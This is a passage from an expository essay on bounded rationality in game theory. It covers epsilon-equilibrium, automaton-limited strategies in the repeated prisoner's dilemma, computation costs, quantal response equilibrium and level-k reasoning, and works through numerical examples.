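In the last round, each firm can produce 37.3 if neither has cheated before, and 40 if one has. At 37.3, each firm earns 16 less than its best response would, which the tolerance allows, and 92 more than if both produced 40. A firm that cheats in the second-to-last round loses that 92, so the firms can sustain any output at which cheating gains no more than 16 + 92 = 108. They can produce about 33.1 each, which earns each firm 181 more than if both produced 40. One round earlier, a firm that cheats would lose 92 + 181 = 273, more than the 225 it could gain by breaking the full cartel. The firms can therefore produce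 the cartel output of 30 each in that round and every round before it.

So the cartel holds in all but the last two rounds, or all but the last four with a tolerance of 0.01. The square-root effect appears again, because a tiny permitted loss in the last round creates a much larger reward for cooperation, and each earlier round builds on it. Benoît and Krishna give a general theorem, which they credit to Chou and Geanakoplos. If players choose from a continuous range and everyone could do better than in the ordinary equilibrium, any positive tolerance is enough to sustain cooperation in a long game between patient players.

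The theorem also shows how little the concept predicts in such games. It covers nearly every combination of average payoffs in which each player gets more than they could guarantee themselves. A firm in the quantity game can't guarantee itself any profit, because its rival could flood the market, so two patient firms could average 1,800 each, or 1,600, or close to zero. Simon's complaint that game theory has too many solutions applies here. Exact equilibrium has the same problem in games that go on forever, and the tolerance extends it to games with a known end.

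### When a stable outcome exists

A tolerance can also create pure-strategy equilibria in games that would otherwise have none. Standard theory lets players randomise in such games, but it isn't always plausible that they do.

Pradelski and Tarbush study games with many players, each with a limited number of actions, in which every payoff is drawn independently at random. Mathematicians already knew that as the number of players grows, the chance that such a game has a pure Nash equilibrium approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Pradelski and Tarbush show that the chance of a pure epsilon-equilibrium approaches 100% for any positive tolerance.

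A count of the possibilities makes this plausible. With 100 players and two actions each, there are 2^100 combinations of actions. In any given combination, each player has a 1 in 2 chance of having chosen the better action, so the chance that all have done so is 1 in 2^100. A game therefore has one pure equilibrium on average, and some games have none. Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that players accept a loss of 0.05. Each player is then satisfied with a probability of about 0.549 instead of 0.5. With 100 players, this raises the average number of combinations that satisfy everyone from 1 to about 11,000.

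Even with an average of 11,000 equilibria, a game could have none, since a few others might have enormous numbers. Pradelski and Tarbush show that this doesn't happen, because combinations of choices that differ for many players are independent of each other, and those that differ for only a few are weakly related.

The result weakens when players' interests conflict. The extreme case is a zero-sum game, in which the payoffs always add up to zero. If payoffs spread over a range of about 1, a tolerance above 0.5 again makes a pure epsilon-equilibrium almost certain in large games. With a tolerance below 0.5 and enough actions per player (four is enough when the tolerance is 0.1), there is almost certainly none. Half the range of payoffs is a large error, so near-optimal play doesn't solve the problem in these games.

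Randomly drawn games also lack the structure of most real ones. Earlier researchers showed that pure epsilon-equilibria exist if each player has little influence on the others, or if players care only about what the others do in aggregate, as firms in a market do. Pradelski and Tarbush note that their random games practically never meet these conditions, so neither set of results implies the other. The existence of 11,000 stable combinations among 2^100 also doesn't mean that players can find one.

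### Where the tolerance comes from

A fair objection to epsilon-equilibrium is that the tolerance is arbitrary. A tolerance of 16 yields a cartel after 15 rounds and a tolerance of 14 doesn't, but nothing in the model determines which tolerance is right.

One answer, from Mailath and colleagues, is to treat ε as a measure of the analyst's uncertainty about payoffs. An economist who models an industry can't know its profits exactly, and small errors in the model could cause them to miss an equilibrium of the real game. They can avoid this by searching for all epsilon-equilibria of the model, with ε set at twice the largest possible payoff error. The bound in the first section guarantees that these include every equilibrium of the real game.

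The converse also holds for pure strategies. If both firms make 37.3, each earns 16 less than it would from its best response. If we add 8 to each firm's profit when both make 37.3, and subtract 8 from its profit from every other choice, making 37.3 becomes an exact best response. An economist who knows profits only to within 8, or half a percent, therefore can't rule out that 37.3 is the exact equilibrium.

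On this view, the large number of equilibria reflects real uncertainty, and an economist who picked one would be claiming to know more than they do. But this defence doesn't apply to the cartel that lasts to the final round. Changing each round's profits by 8 can't remove a temptation of 225, so that cartel is not a subgame-perfect equilibrium of any game with nearly the same payoffs. Every contemporaneous equilibrium in pure strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of some such game, which is the main reason Mailath and colleagues prefer them.

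The defence also fails for some strategies that involve chance. Suppose one action always yields 1 more than another, and a player picks the worse one 1% of the time. The average loss is only 0.01, so the player meets the epsilon-equilibrium condition with an epsilon of 0.01. But no slight change to the payoffs would make the worse action worth choosing. Epsilon-equilibrium treats a rare serious mistake and a constant trivial one as equivalent if their average losses are equal.

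A deeper problem for the study of bounded rationality is that the players in the altered game are perfectly rational. The defence justifies the tolerance ε by attributing the imperfection to the economist instead of the players. For ε to describe the players' own limits, it has to be derived from those limits, for example from the effort needed to find a better strategy.

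## Counting computation as a cost

A game can include the effort of finding a better strategy as a cost subtracted from players' payoffs. If both firms in the quantity game make 37⅓ units out of habit, each could earn 16 more by playing its best response. But if working out the best response and switching to it costs a firm 16 or more, neither firm gains by changing, so the habit is an exact Nash equilibrium of the game with that cost included. Halpern and Pass (2014) point out in *Algorithmic Rationality* that charging players slightly more than ε for switching turns any epsilon-equilibrium into an exact one.

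When computation counts as a cost, a player with limited computing power still optimises, but chooses a method of computing as well as an action. In one of Halpern and Pass's examples, a player sees a long odd number and has to say whether it is prime. A right answer pays $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer pays $1. In standard game theory computing is free, so the player should work out the answer however long the number is. Most people would take the dollar if the number were long enough, and that is the better choice if the computation would cost them more than a dollar.

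### Strategies as small machines

Much of the early work on this idea concerned repeated games. Game theorists described a strategy as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies an action, and a rule determines the next state from what the other player just did. The size of a strategy is the number of states in the smallest machine that can carry it out.

Suppose two players repeat this prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds and know the length from the start:

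| | Cooperate | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Cheat** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Backward induction leads them to cheat in every round and earn 50 each, instead of the 150 each they would get by cooperating throughout.

Some cooperative strategies need very small machines. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, so it needs two states, one that cooperates and one that cheats. Grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player cheats and then cheats forever, also needs two.

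A machine needs 50 states to cooperate for 49 rounds and cheat only in the 50th. Against a partner who keeps cooperating, it receives the same input every round, so if it returned to a state it had used earlier in those 49 rounds, it would repeat the same cooperative moves forever and never cheat. It therefore needs 49 different cooperating states and one that cheats.

Suppose neither player can use more than 49 states, and both use grim trigger. A player who first cheats in round 49 gains nothing, getting 5 and then 1 instead of 3 and 3, and a player who cheats earlier loses. Cheating only in round 50, the last round, would raise a player's payoff, but a 49-state machine cannot count that far. Cooperation throughout is therefore an exact equilibrium, although both players know when the game ends.

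Tit for tat needs a tighter limit on the number of states because it forgives. A machine with 25 states can cheat in rounds 25 and 50. Cheating in round 25 loses 1, because the machine gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. Cheating in round 50, the last round, gains 2, so the machine comes out ahead by 1. Two players using tit for tat are therefore in equilibrium only if neither can use more than 24 states.

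Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) showed that cooperation can survive even when machines have far more states than the game has rounds. His later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, gives the exact statement. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both machines have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which the players randomise and each player's average payoff is within 1/k of the cooperative payoff. With k = 10, the players average at least 2.9 a round, even if their machines have as many as T^10 states.

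Such machines could easily count the rounds if they had nothing else to remember. Halpern and Pass explain that in the equilibria, players must also remember a sequence of random moves, which takes up many states. They doubt that this explains why people cooperate, because the strategies are complicated and need large machines.

The result fails if the machines are large enough. A machine with a separate state for every possible history of the other player's moves can carry out any strategy. In the 50-round game that takes about 10^15 states, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the game. Neyman notes that with limits that high, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as with no limit.

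Limits on automaton size also allow many outcomes besides cooperation. According to *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, which extends the result to two-player games in general, the equilibrium payoffs of long games come to include essentially every feasible combination that gives each player at least what they could guarantee themselves. Radner's tolerance also allowed a similarly wide range of equilibria.

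When the players' interests conflict, a larger machine can have an advantage, but only if it is far larger. Suppose two machines play matching pennies forever, and the smaller one has 20 states. It can pick 20 moves at random and repeat them. There are about a million such sequences, and the larger machine has to identify which one it faces. A theorem by Elchanan Ben-Porath, included in Neyman's survey, shows that the smaller machine can secure nearly its ordinary equilibrium payoff unless the larger one is exponentially bigger.

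### A preference for simplicity

Neyman's players have a fixed limit on the size of their machines and no preference for smaller machines within it. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) instead gives players a preference for simplicity. They maximise their average payoff and, among machines that earn the same, choose the one with the fewest states.

If the dilemma has no last round, ordinary players can cooperate forever by using grim trigger, but players with even the slightest preference for simpler machines cannot. When both always cooperate, the state that punishes cheating is never used. Each player would therefore switch to a one-state machine that always cooperates, since the play would stay the same. Either could then earn 5 a round by always cheating while the other cooperates.

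The argument applies to any two machines that cooperate from the start, including a pair playing tit for tat. If the threat of punishment works, the machines never use the states that would carry it out, so Rubinstein's players remove those states.

Abreu and Rubinstein (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied players who choose their machines once, before the game begins. Cooperation can then return. Suppose each machine defects for two rounds and then cooperates, restarting whenever the other player departs from this pattern. Two such machines cooperate from round three onwards, and the first two rounds don't affect the average payoff over an endless game. Each machine needs three states, and a player who dropped one could no longer follow the pattern and would average less than 3. But this works only if the players can't change machines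 later. In Rubinstein's 1986 model the choice must be optimal at every stage, so after round two the players would drop the states they no longer needed, and cooperation would unravel again.

Chen (2010), in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, objects that Rubinstein's players simplify without considering how the other player will react. Chen defines a lean equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium in which no player can switch to a simpler strategy and still leave the players in a Nash equilibrium. A pair of grim triggers is a lean equilibrium because the only simpler machine that is a best response always cooperates, and a player who adopted it would give the other a reason to cheat.

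Every equilibrium of the kind Rubinstein and Abreu studied, in which players care first about payoff and second about simplicity, is also lean. Chen also shows that, under mild conditions, any Nash equilibrium can be simplified step by step into a lean one. But Chen's players have to work out how others would respond to each simplification, which is demanding for people who prefer simplicity.

Penalising machines for their size can also undermine cooperation in a game of known length. In *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information processing costs*, Ho simulated the evolution of a population of machines with a genetic algorithm, which copies, combines and mutates the more successful strategies. The machines mostly cheated at first and came to cooperate, but cooperation broke down when Ho penalised size.

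### Choosing a program

Halpern and Pass generalise these models by letting players choose any computer program. A player's payoff depends on the actions the programs produce and on the programs' complexity, which can mean running time, memory, program length or the difficulty of randomising. The definition of Nash equilibrium stays the same, with programs in place of strategies.

But an equilibrium may no longer exist. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, the only equilibrium without costs is for both players to choose each action a third of the time. If randomising costs a small extra amount c, the game has no equilibrium.

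If a player randomises in equilibrium, each action in the mix must have the same expected payoff. Playing one of them every time would earn as much and save c, the cost of randomising, so in any equilibrium both players must choose a definite action. But if both choose the same one, either could win by switching, and if they choose different ones, the loser could win by switching. So there is no equilibrium, however small c is.

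If both players choose each action a third of the time, each could gain only c by switching to a fixed action, which would also earn 0 on average but avoid the charge. They are therefore in an epsilon-equilibrium with an epsilon of c.

Halpern and Pass get a similar result without penalizing randomness. Suppose players can toss coins and the first 10,000 steps of computing carry no penalty. After any fixed number of tosses, every probability is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so it can't equal exactly one third. A player can come close by tossing twice, assigning one action to each of three outcomes, and repeating if the fourth comes up. After ten attempts, the chance of still having no answer is less than one in a million. A player who then gives up and plays rock is slightly predictable, and the opponent can exploit that by always playing paper. So again no exact equilibrium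 exists, but the players can get within a millionth of one.

An equilibrium always exists if randomising is free and players choose from a finite list of deterministic programs or random mixtures of them. Halpern and Pass justify treating randomising as free with the interpretation from the first section, in which each player takes a definite action and the probabilities describe the opponent's uncertainty about it.

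They also argue that a strategy need only look random to an opponent with limited computing power. Professional tennis players switch the direction of their serves more often than a random sequence would. A receiver could in principle exploit this, but working out the pattern takes effort and may break the receiver's concentration.

### The price of keeping count

Halpern and Pass explain cooperation in a dilemma of known length by charging for memory. Take the payoffs above and suppose that each round's payoff is worth 90% as much as the previous round's. Against tit for tat, the best strategy is to cooperate until the last round and then cheat, which gains 2 in that round. Seen from the start of a 50-round game, this is worth only

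2 × 0.9^50 ≈ 0.01,

compared with about 27 for cooperating throughout. A player who wants the extra 0.01 has to keep count of the rounds, so even a tiny charge for memory makes it not worth having. In shorter games the charge has to be larger:

| Number of rounds | Value of cheating in the last round, seen from the start |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.01 |

A player without memory can't tell round 50 from round 2, so it could only try to cheat in the last round by cheating at random. That would mostly provoke retaliation early on, when the player has the most to lose. Tit for tat is therefore a best response to itself.

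The result depends on giving tit for tat no complexity cost. Halpern and Pass treat the other player's last move as an input that arrives each round, so copying it takes no memory. If tit for tat had even a slightly higher cost than always cooperating, players would choose to always cooperate, and cooperation would collapse as it does in Rubinstein's model. So the explanation requires copying to have the same cost as ignoring the other player, and counting rounds to have a higher one. This seems plausible for people, but it is an assumption about psychology.

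Like Radner's model, this one measures the gain from cheating as of the start of the game. But Mailath and colleagues' objection to Radner is weaker here, because a player who hasn't been counting rounds doesn't know that it is round 50.

Halpern and Pass suggest an experiment in which some players can see how many rounds remain. If those players cheated more at the end than the others, that would be evidence that keeping count has a mental cost. They add that competitive swimmers use counters that show how many laps are left.

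Such tests matter because, as Halpern and Pass acknowledge, one can make practically any strategy optimal by assigning high enough costs to all the others. They reply that people do stick with strategies they know to be imperfect because changing takes effort. That is true, but a cost can explain behaviour only if there is evidence of its size besides the behaviour itself.

### Costs in zero-sum and potential games

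Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai, in *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*, study a simpler model in which players choose from a finite list of strategies, each with a fixed cost whatever the opponent does. The cost of randomising is the average cost of the strategies in the mix, with nothing added for the randomising itself, so an equilibrium always exists.

In their example, two players prepare for a computer chess match with a $100,000 prize. Each can buy a basic program for $10,000 or an advanced one for $50,000. The table gives White's and then Black's average net earnings in thousands of dollars, with White's chance of winning in brackets.

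| | Black: basic | Black: advanced |
|---|---|---|
| **White: basic** | 45, 35 (55%) | 3, 37 (13%) |
| **White: advanced** | 43, −3 (93%) | 1, −1 (51%) |

White is the favourite whenever the two have the same program. The advanced program costs $40,000 more than the basic one. It raises White's chance of winning by 38 percentage points, which is worth only $38,000, but it raises Black's by 42 points, which is worth the extra cost. So White buys the basic program and Black buys the advanced one. This small difference in what computing is worth to each side makes Black the favourite, with an 87% chance of winning.

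With costs included, the players' payoffs no longer add up to a constant, so the game is no longer zero-sum in the broad sense. But Ben-Sasson and colleagues show that it keeps the most useful properties of a zero-sum game. If each player paid the cost of their program to the opponent, the payoffs would always add up to the prize again. Neither player can affect how much the opponent pays them, so this change leaves the best responses and equilibria the same.

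Players can therefore find an equilibrium by simple learning. In fictitious play, each player tracks how often the opponent has chosen each strategy and plays a best response to those frequencies. The frequencies converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and the theorem extends this result to such games with strategy costs.

The other class the paper studies is potential games. In these games, when one player changes strategy alone, a single function of everyone's choices changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Commuters choosing routes through traffic are one example. Each improvement a player makes raises the function, which can't rise forever, so the players end up in a pure equilibrium. The same argument works with costs once everyone's costs are subtracted from the function. Commuters who dislike complicated routes will still reach an equilibrium if they keep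 making improvements.

### Poachers with short memories

Fictitious play needs a complete record of the opponent's moves. *Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games* (Liu and Halpern, 2023) studies players who can remember only part of that record.

In their game, a poacher and a ranger each choose one of several sites in every round. The poacher loses 1 if they choose the same site. Otherwise the poacher gains 1 if there is a rhino at the site he chose. The ranger's payoff is the opposite of the poacher's. Both know the chance of a rhino at each site. Suppose there are four sites, with chances of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. In equilibrium the ranger mostly guards the richer sites, while the poacher visits the poorest site most often, about 31% of the time, and the richest only 20%. As in uneven matching pennies, each player's probabilities have to keep the other indifferent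 among the sites.

Liu and Halpern simulated players who remember a limited number of their opponent's moves. Once their memory is full, each new observation replaces a randomly chosen old one. They always choose a best response to what they remember. With room for 1,000 observations, both players came close to equilibrium over 1,000 rounds. With room for only 10, the poacher moved towards visiting sites in proportion to the chance of finding a rhino, a pattern known as probability matching.

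This happens because a small sample fluctuates. When the poacher's memory understates how often the ranger visits several sites, the one of them with the most rhinos usually looks best. So the poacher's errors favour the rich sites, although the poacher always responds optimally to what is in memory.

Liu and Halpern also let the poacher count a visit by the ranger twice if it ended in capture. This raised the poacher's average payoff from 0.098 to 0.165 when both players could remember 1,000 observations. A ranger with a long memory tends to return to the same site, so a poacher who is quick to avoid it does better. But a ranger who played the equilibrium strategy would have limited any poacher to the equilibrium payoff of about 0.1. Against rangers whose strategy didn't respond to the poacher, all eight poacher strategies they compared did about equally well. So this apparent bias helps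 only against an imperfect opponent who adapts.

In an experiment, 94 people played the poacher in two games of 100 rounds each against a simulated ranger. Most visited sites roughly in proportion to the chance of finding a rhino there, and a simulated poacher that could hold only two observations matched this pattern most closely. It matched their moves from one round to the next less accurately. People returned to a site 35% of the time after being caught there and 49% of the time after catching a rhino, while the simulated poacher returned 0% and 87% of the time.

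The study is therefore good evidence that memory limits can produce probability matching, but weaker evidence that people use this procedure. It also doesn't show that the procedure is the best use of a small memory, since Liu and Halpern chose the memory's update rule themselves and compared it with only a few alternatives.

### The cost of deciding how much to compute

All these models leave out the computation needed to find the best strategy. In Halpern and Pass's model, for example, running a program lowers a player's utility, but finding out which program is best does not. Simon had made the same objection to earlier theories.

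Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, states the problem formally. Let P be the original decision problem, and F(P) the problem of how much effort to spend on P. Solving F(P) also takes effort, which creates a new problem F(F(P)), and so on. Conlisk sees no reason to expect this sequence to converge, or to expect any limit to describe a real decision maker. Economists noticed the difficulty early but rarely pursued it, and Conlisk found only three papers that discussed it in detail. Leif Johansen, who mentioned it, concluded that "At some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds."

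The quantity game illustrates F(P). Suppose the rival makes 40 and a firm habitually makes 30, which is 10 short of its best response. Each hour of analysis halves the remaining gap and costs the firm 5.

| Hours | Output | Profit forgone | Cost of analysis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 35 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 6.25 | 10 | 16.25 |
| 3 | 38.75 | 1.56 | 15 | 16.56 |

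The best choice is to stop after two hours and make 37.5 units. But a firm that knew all the figures in this table would know that its habitual output was 10 units short, and could make 10 more. Conlisk avoids this problem by making the results of deliberation partly random, so a firm can know how much analysis usually helps without knowing the answer in advance. The firm still needs to know how far off its habits usually are.

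Economists call the solution to F(P) an optimally imperfect decision. Conlisk defends it against the charge that it reintroduces perfect rationality. The firm in the example chooses the right amount of analysis but still produces the wrong quantity, whereas a perfectly rational firm would get both right.

Conlisk's main reply to the regress is that it makes sense to ask what the best decision is and how much effort to spend looking for it, but the later questions become too convoluted to describe anything people do. The example gives this some support. Spending three hours instead of two costs the firm only 0.31, while doing no analysis costs it 83.75, so a rough answer to the question of how long to think can be good enough. This need not hold in general. If a single wrong move could bankrupt the firm, a poor guess about when to stop thinking might cost it as much as not thinking at all.

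Another reply, which Simon partly accepted, is that experience can teach people how much to think. Conlisk considers the conditions for this delicate, because the problems must stay hard enough that thinking remains costly, and each must call for the same amount of effort. Ben-Sasson and colleagues' results support the reply, because in their two classes of games, simple learning leads players to an equilibrium that takes the costs into account. In zero-sum games, some learning methods require players to observe only their own payoffs. But the players must choose repeatedly from a short list of strategies whose costs stay the same.

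Halpern and Pass defend their model similarly, as appropriate for players with enough experience to know how the programs behave. For other players, they suggest starting with a few familiar programs, one of which is to think, which may produce new programs to choose from. At any point, a player could keep thinking or stop and act. They recognise that this raises the question of what an optimal decision means for someone who has not yet worked out the relevant probabilities and payoffs.

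## Modelling the errors: noisy choice and truncated reasoning

A theorist can describe a player's mistakes directly, without asking how much the player should compute. People often make mistakes that lose them little, but usually avoid those that would lose them a lot. Epsilon-equilibrium doesn't capture this pattern, since it limits only the average loss. If the pattern is regular enough, theorists can build it into the definition of equilibrium.

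The idea of noisy choice comes from experiments on perception, as Goeree, Holt and Palfrey explain in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005). When people are asked which of two lights is brighter, they are almost always right if the difference is large and close to guessing if it is small. Economists applied the same pattern to choices between actions, with expected payoff in place of brightness.

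### Quantal response equilibrium

*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) extended this kind of noisy choice to games. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), players choose better actions more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best. Each player's choice probabilities are a noisy response to expected payoffs, which depend on the other players' actual choice probabilities. Players therefore predict correctly how often others will choose each action, even though they make mistakes in their own choices.

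The most common version uses the logit formula:

probability of an action = exp(λ × its expected payoff) / (sum of exp(λ × expected payoff) over all the player's actions).

When the precision λ is zero, the player chooses every action equally often. As λ grows, the player comes closer to always choosing the best action. With two actions, the choice probabilities depend only on λ and the gap between the payoffs. When λ is 1, a player chooses the better action 52% of the time if it pays 0.1 more, 73% if it pays 1 more, and over 99% if it pays 5 more. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so λ, like ε, is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the payoffs.

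In the two-firm quantity game, a firm's loss is the square of its distance from its best response, so the formula gives a bell curve of outputs centred on the best response. At a precision of 0.02, about two thirds of a firm's outputs lie within 5 units of its best response, and its average loss is 25. The firms still average 40 units each, as in exact equilibrium, because a rival's output affects a firm's expected profit only through its average, and errors above and below the best response cancel out.

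### Noise in uneven matching pennies

Errors do not cancel out in uneven matching pennies, where Row wins 9 at Top-Left and 1 at Bottom-Right. Let p be the probability of Top and r the probability of Left. Top pays Row 9r and Bottom pays 1 − r, while Left pays Column 1 − p and Right pays p. The logit equilibrium solves

p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(10r − 1))) and r = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(1 − 2p))).

There is no neat formula for the solution, but a computer finds it easily:

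| Precision λ | Row plays Top | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 42% |
| 1 | 89% | 31% |
| 3 | 80% | 15% |
| 10 | 61% | 10% |
| 100 | 51% | 10% |
| No limit (exact equilibrium) | 50% | 10% |

In exact equilibrium, the prize of 9 has no effect on how Row plays, but in the noisy equilibrium it makes Row favour Top at every precision above zero. If Row played Top half the time, Column would be indifferent between Left and Right. An exact player who is indifferent may choose any mix, including the one-in-ten mix that keeps Row indifferent too, but a noisy player chooses each action half the time. Top would then give Row an expected payoff of 4.5 and Bottom 0.5, so Row would play Top more often. Column avoids Left only to the extent that Row favours Top, and the two tendencies balance with Row playing Top more than half the time. Even at a precision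 of 10, where each player loses only about 0.02 on average, Row plays Top 61% of the time.

Goeree and colleagues prove that this holds for a wide class of noisy choice rules, not only the logit formula. In a game of the same form, raising Row's prize under any of these rules makes Row choose Top more often and Column choose Left less often.

As the precision grows without limit, logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria. McKelvey and Palfrey show that in almost every game this process also selects a single Nash equilibrium, which partly answers Simon's complaint that there are too many solutions. But the selection depends on the logit formula, so someone who doubts the formula has little reason to trust the selection.

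### Noise as the result of limited information processing

One justification for the logit formula is that players misjudge payoffs. Suppose a player sees each action's expected payoff plus a random error and chooses whichever looks best. If the errors are independent and follow the extreme value distribution, which is bell-like, the logit formula gives the player's choice probabilities.

Xu, Pushp and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Making Among Bounded Rational Agents*, derive it instead from a limit on how much information a player can process. Suppose a player has a habit, which is the probability h(a) of taking each action a without any thought. With some thought, the player can adopt a different strategy, s(a). The standard measure of how far the strategy departs from the habit, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

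D = sum over actions of s(a) × ln(s(a)/h(a)).

D is zero if the player follows the habit. Turning an even chance between two actions into a certain choice takes one bit of information, which is 0.69 in these units. If processing a unit of information costs 1/λ, the player maximises

average payoff − D/λ.

A fixed limit on D leads to the same problem, with 1/λ as the price at which the player uses exactly the amount allowed.

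To solve it, give each action the weight w(a) = h(a) × exp(λ × payoff of a)/Z, where Z is the number that makes the weights add up to 1. Multiplying the player's objective by λ and rearranging gives

ln Z − (sum over actions of s(a) × ln(s(a)/w(a))).

The player can't affect ln Z. The other term is the divergence between the strategy and the weights w, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The best strategy is therefore w, which is the logit formula if the habit is to choose every action equally often.

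Take Row at a precision of 1, when Column plays Left 31% of the time. Top then pays 2.79 and Bottom 0.69.

| Row's strategy | Average payoff | Cost of information | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half the time (habit) | 1.74 | 0 | 1.74 |
| Top 89% of the time (logit) | 2.56 | 0.35 | 2.21 |
| Always Top | 2.79 | 0.69 | 2.10 |

Row's remaining mistakes are worth making, because removing them would cost more than it would gain.

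Xu and colleagues used this model to steer simulated drones that had to swap places without colliding. When one drone had a much lower precision than the others, it climbed out of the way and took a longer path; with a much higher precision, it flew almost straight and the others moved aside.

The derivation gives the precision a meaning, but its measure of effort is crude. In the example where a player must say whether a number is prime, going from a 50-50 guess to the right answer takes one bit whether the number has three digits or three hundred. D measures how much the player's behaviour changes, which can be a poor guide to how much calculation the change requires. Simon's regress also returns, since finding the best strategy under the limit requires knowing the payoffs of all the actions.

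### Reasoning that stops after k steps

Boundedly rational players may also reason clearly but stop after a few steps. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player acts without thinking strategically, often at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on.

Level-k reasoning uses the same calculation that programmers use to find an equilibrium by repeated best response. They start from a guess, replace every player's strategy with the best response to the current ones, and repeat until nothing changes. A level-k player stops after k rounds, even if the strategies are still changing.

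In the two-firm game, a firm's best response to a rival's output of q is 60 − q/2. Suppose a level-0 firm produces nothing. The table shows the outcome when two firms of the same level compete.

| Level | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm | Loss of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 3,600 |
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 1,800 | 225 |
| 3 | 45 | 30 | 1,350 | 56.3 |
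| 4 | 37.5 | 45 | 1,687.5 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 41.25 | 37.5 | 1,546.9 | 3.5 |

The outputs alternate above and below 40, getting closer each time. Each step halves the distance to 40, which cuts the loss to a quarter of its previous size, so firms that stop after four or five steps are close to equilibrium. Profits do not rise steadily with the level. Two level-2 firms earn the cartel's profit without colluding, because each wrongly expects its rival to produce 60.

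Reasoning further can reduce welfare. Yi and Wei (2024), in *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets*, study a market in which a profit-seeking firm competes with a public supplier that aims to maximise social welfare. Welfare is highest when the supplier reasons one level further than the firm, because its belief about the firm is then correct. If it reasons further than that, it overestimates the firm's level of reasoning.

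With three firms, the best response when each of the others makes q is 60 − q, and the equilibrium is 30 each. If all three start at 20, the best response is 40, the best response to that is 20, and the outputs keep alternating between the two. Three firms of the same level each produce 10 units more or less than the equilibrium output and have a loss of 400, however far they reason. With four firms, the best response is 60 − 1.5q and the equilibrium is 24 each. Starting from 20, the outputs run 30, 15, 37.5, 3.75 and so on, and end up alternating between 0 and 60.

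The difference comes from how strongly a firm reacts to its rivals. Each step of reasoning multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 0.5 with two firms, by 1 with three, and by 1.5 with four. Stopping early does little harm only when each step removes much of the remaining distance.

Even when each step of reasoning moves play towards equilibrium, a few steps can leave it far away. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe a game in which two firms each name a price between 60 and 160. The cheaper firm sells one unit, and the other sells 0.8 of a unit but has to match the lower price. Each firm gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to charge 60. A level-1 firm, which best responds to a random price, charges 133, and levels 2 and 3 charge 132 and 131. Reaching 60 takes more than 70 steps.

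In the cognitive hierarchy model, proposed by the economists Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin Kuan Chong in 2004, a player of level k expects to meet a mixture of all the lower levels instead of only the level just below. The proportions follow a Poisson distribution, which is set by a single number, the average level. If that average is 1.5, the three firms that started at 20 produce 40 at level 1, 28 at level 2, 29.2 at level 3 and 29.4 at level 4. Averaging over several levels damps the cycle because the high and low outputs largely offset each other.

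Noise can also damp a cycle. Suppose the players in uneven matching pennies start by choosing each action half the time, then repeatedly make logit responses to each other instead of exact ones. At a precision of 1, Row's probability of Top moves from 50% to 98%, then 85%, then 91%, and settles at the quantal response equilibrium of 89%. At a precision of 10, Row swings between almost always and almost never playing Top, and the probability never settles at the equilibrium of 61%.

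In *M Equilibrium*, Goeree and Louis (2018) object that quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is inconsistent, because it assumes that players who make mistakes can solve equations that even a fully rational player could solve only approximately, with a computer. But if players are imprecise enough, simple repeated responses can lead them to the solution. More precise players may have to learn it from experience. Goeree and colleagues accept that QRE suits players who have had a chance to learn, and recommend models of step-by-step reasoning for games played only once.

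Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer treat the cognitive hierarchy as a version of QRE in which players differ in precision and each underestimates the others' precision (*Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*).

### Can these models fit anything?

The logit formula is only one of many ways to describe errors. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) showed that if theorists may choose the distribution of the errors freely, QRE can match any behaviour in any game, as long as that behaviour gives every action some chance of being played. This remains true if the errors must average zero and be either independent across actions or identically distributed across actions, and fails only if they must be both.

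With suitably chosen errors, even absurd play can be a quantal response equilibrium. Suppose that in uneven matching pennies Row plays Bottom 90% of the time and Column plays Left 80% of the time. Row's expected payoff is then 7.2 from Top and only 0.2 from Bottom. Suppose also that Row judges Top's payoff correctly, but overestimates Bottom's by 8 nine times in ten and underestimates it by 72 one time in ten. These errors average zero, yet nine times in ten Bottom seems to be worth 8.2, so Row plays it. Similar errors account for Column's play, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

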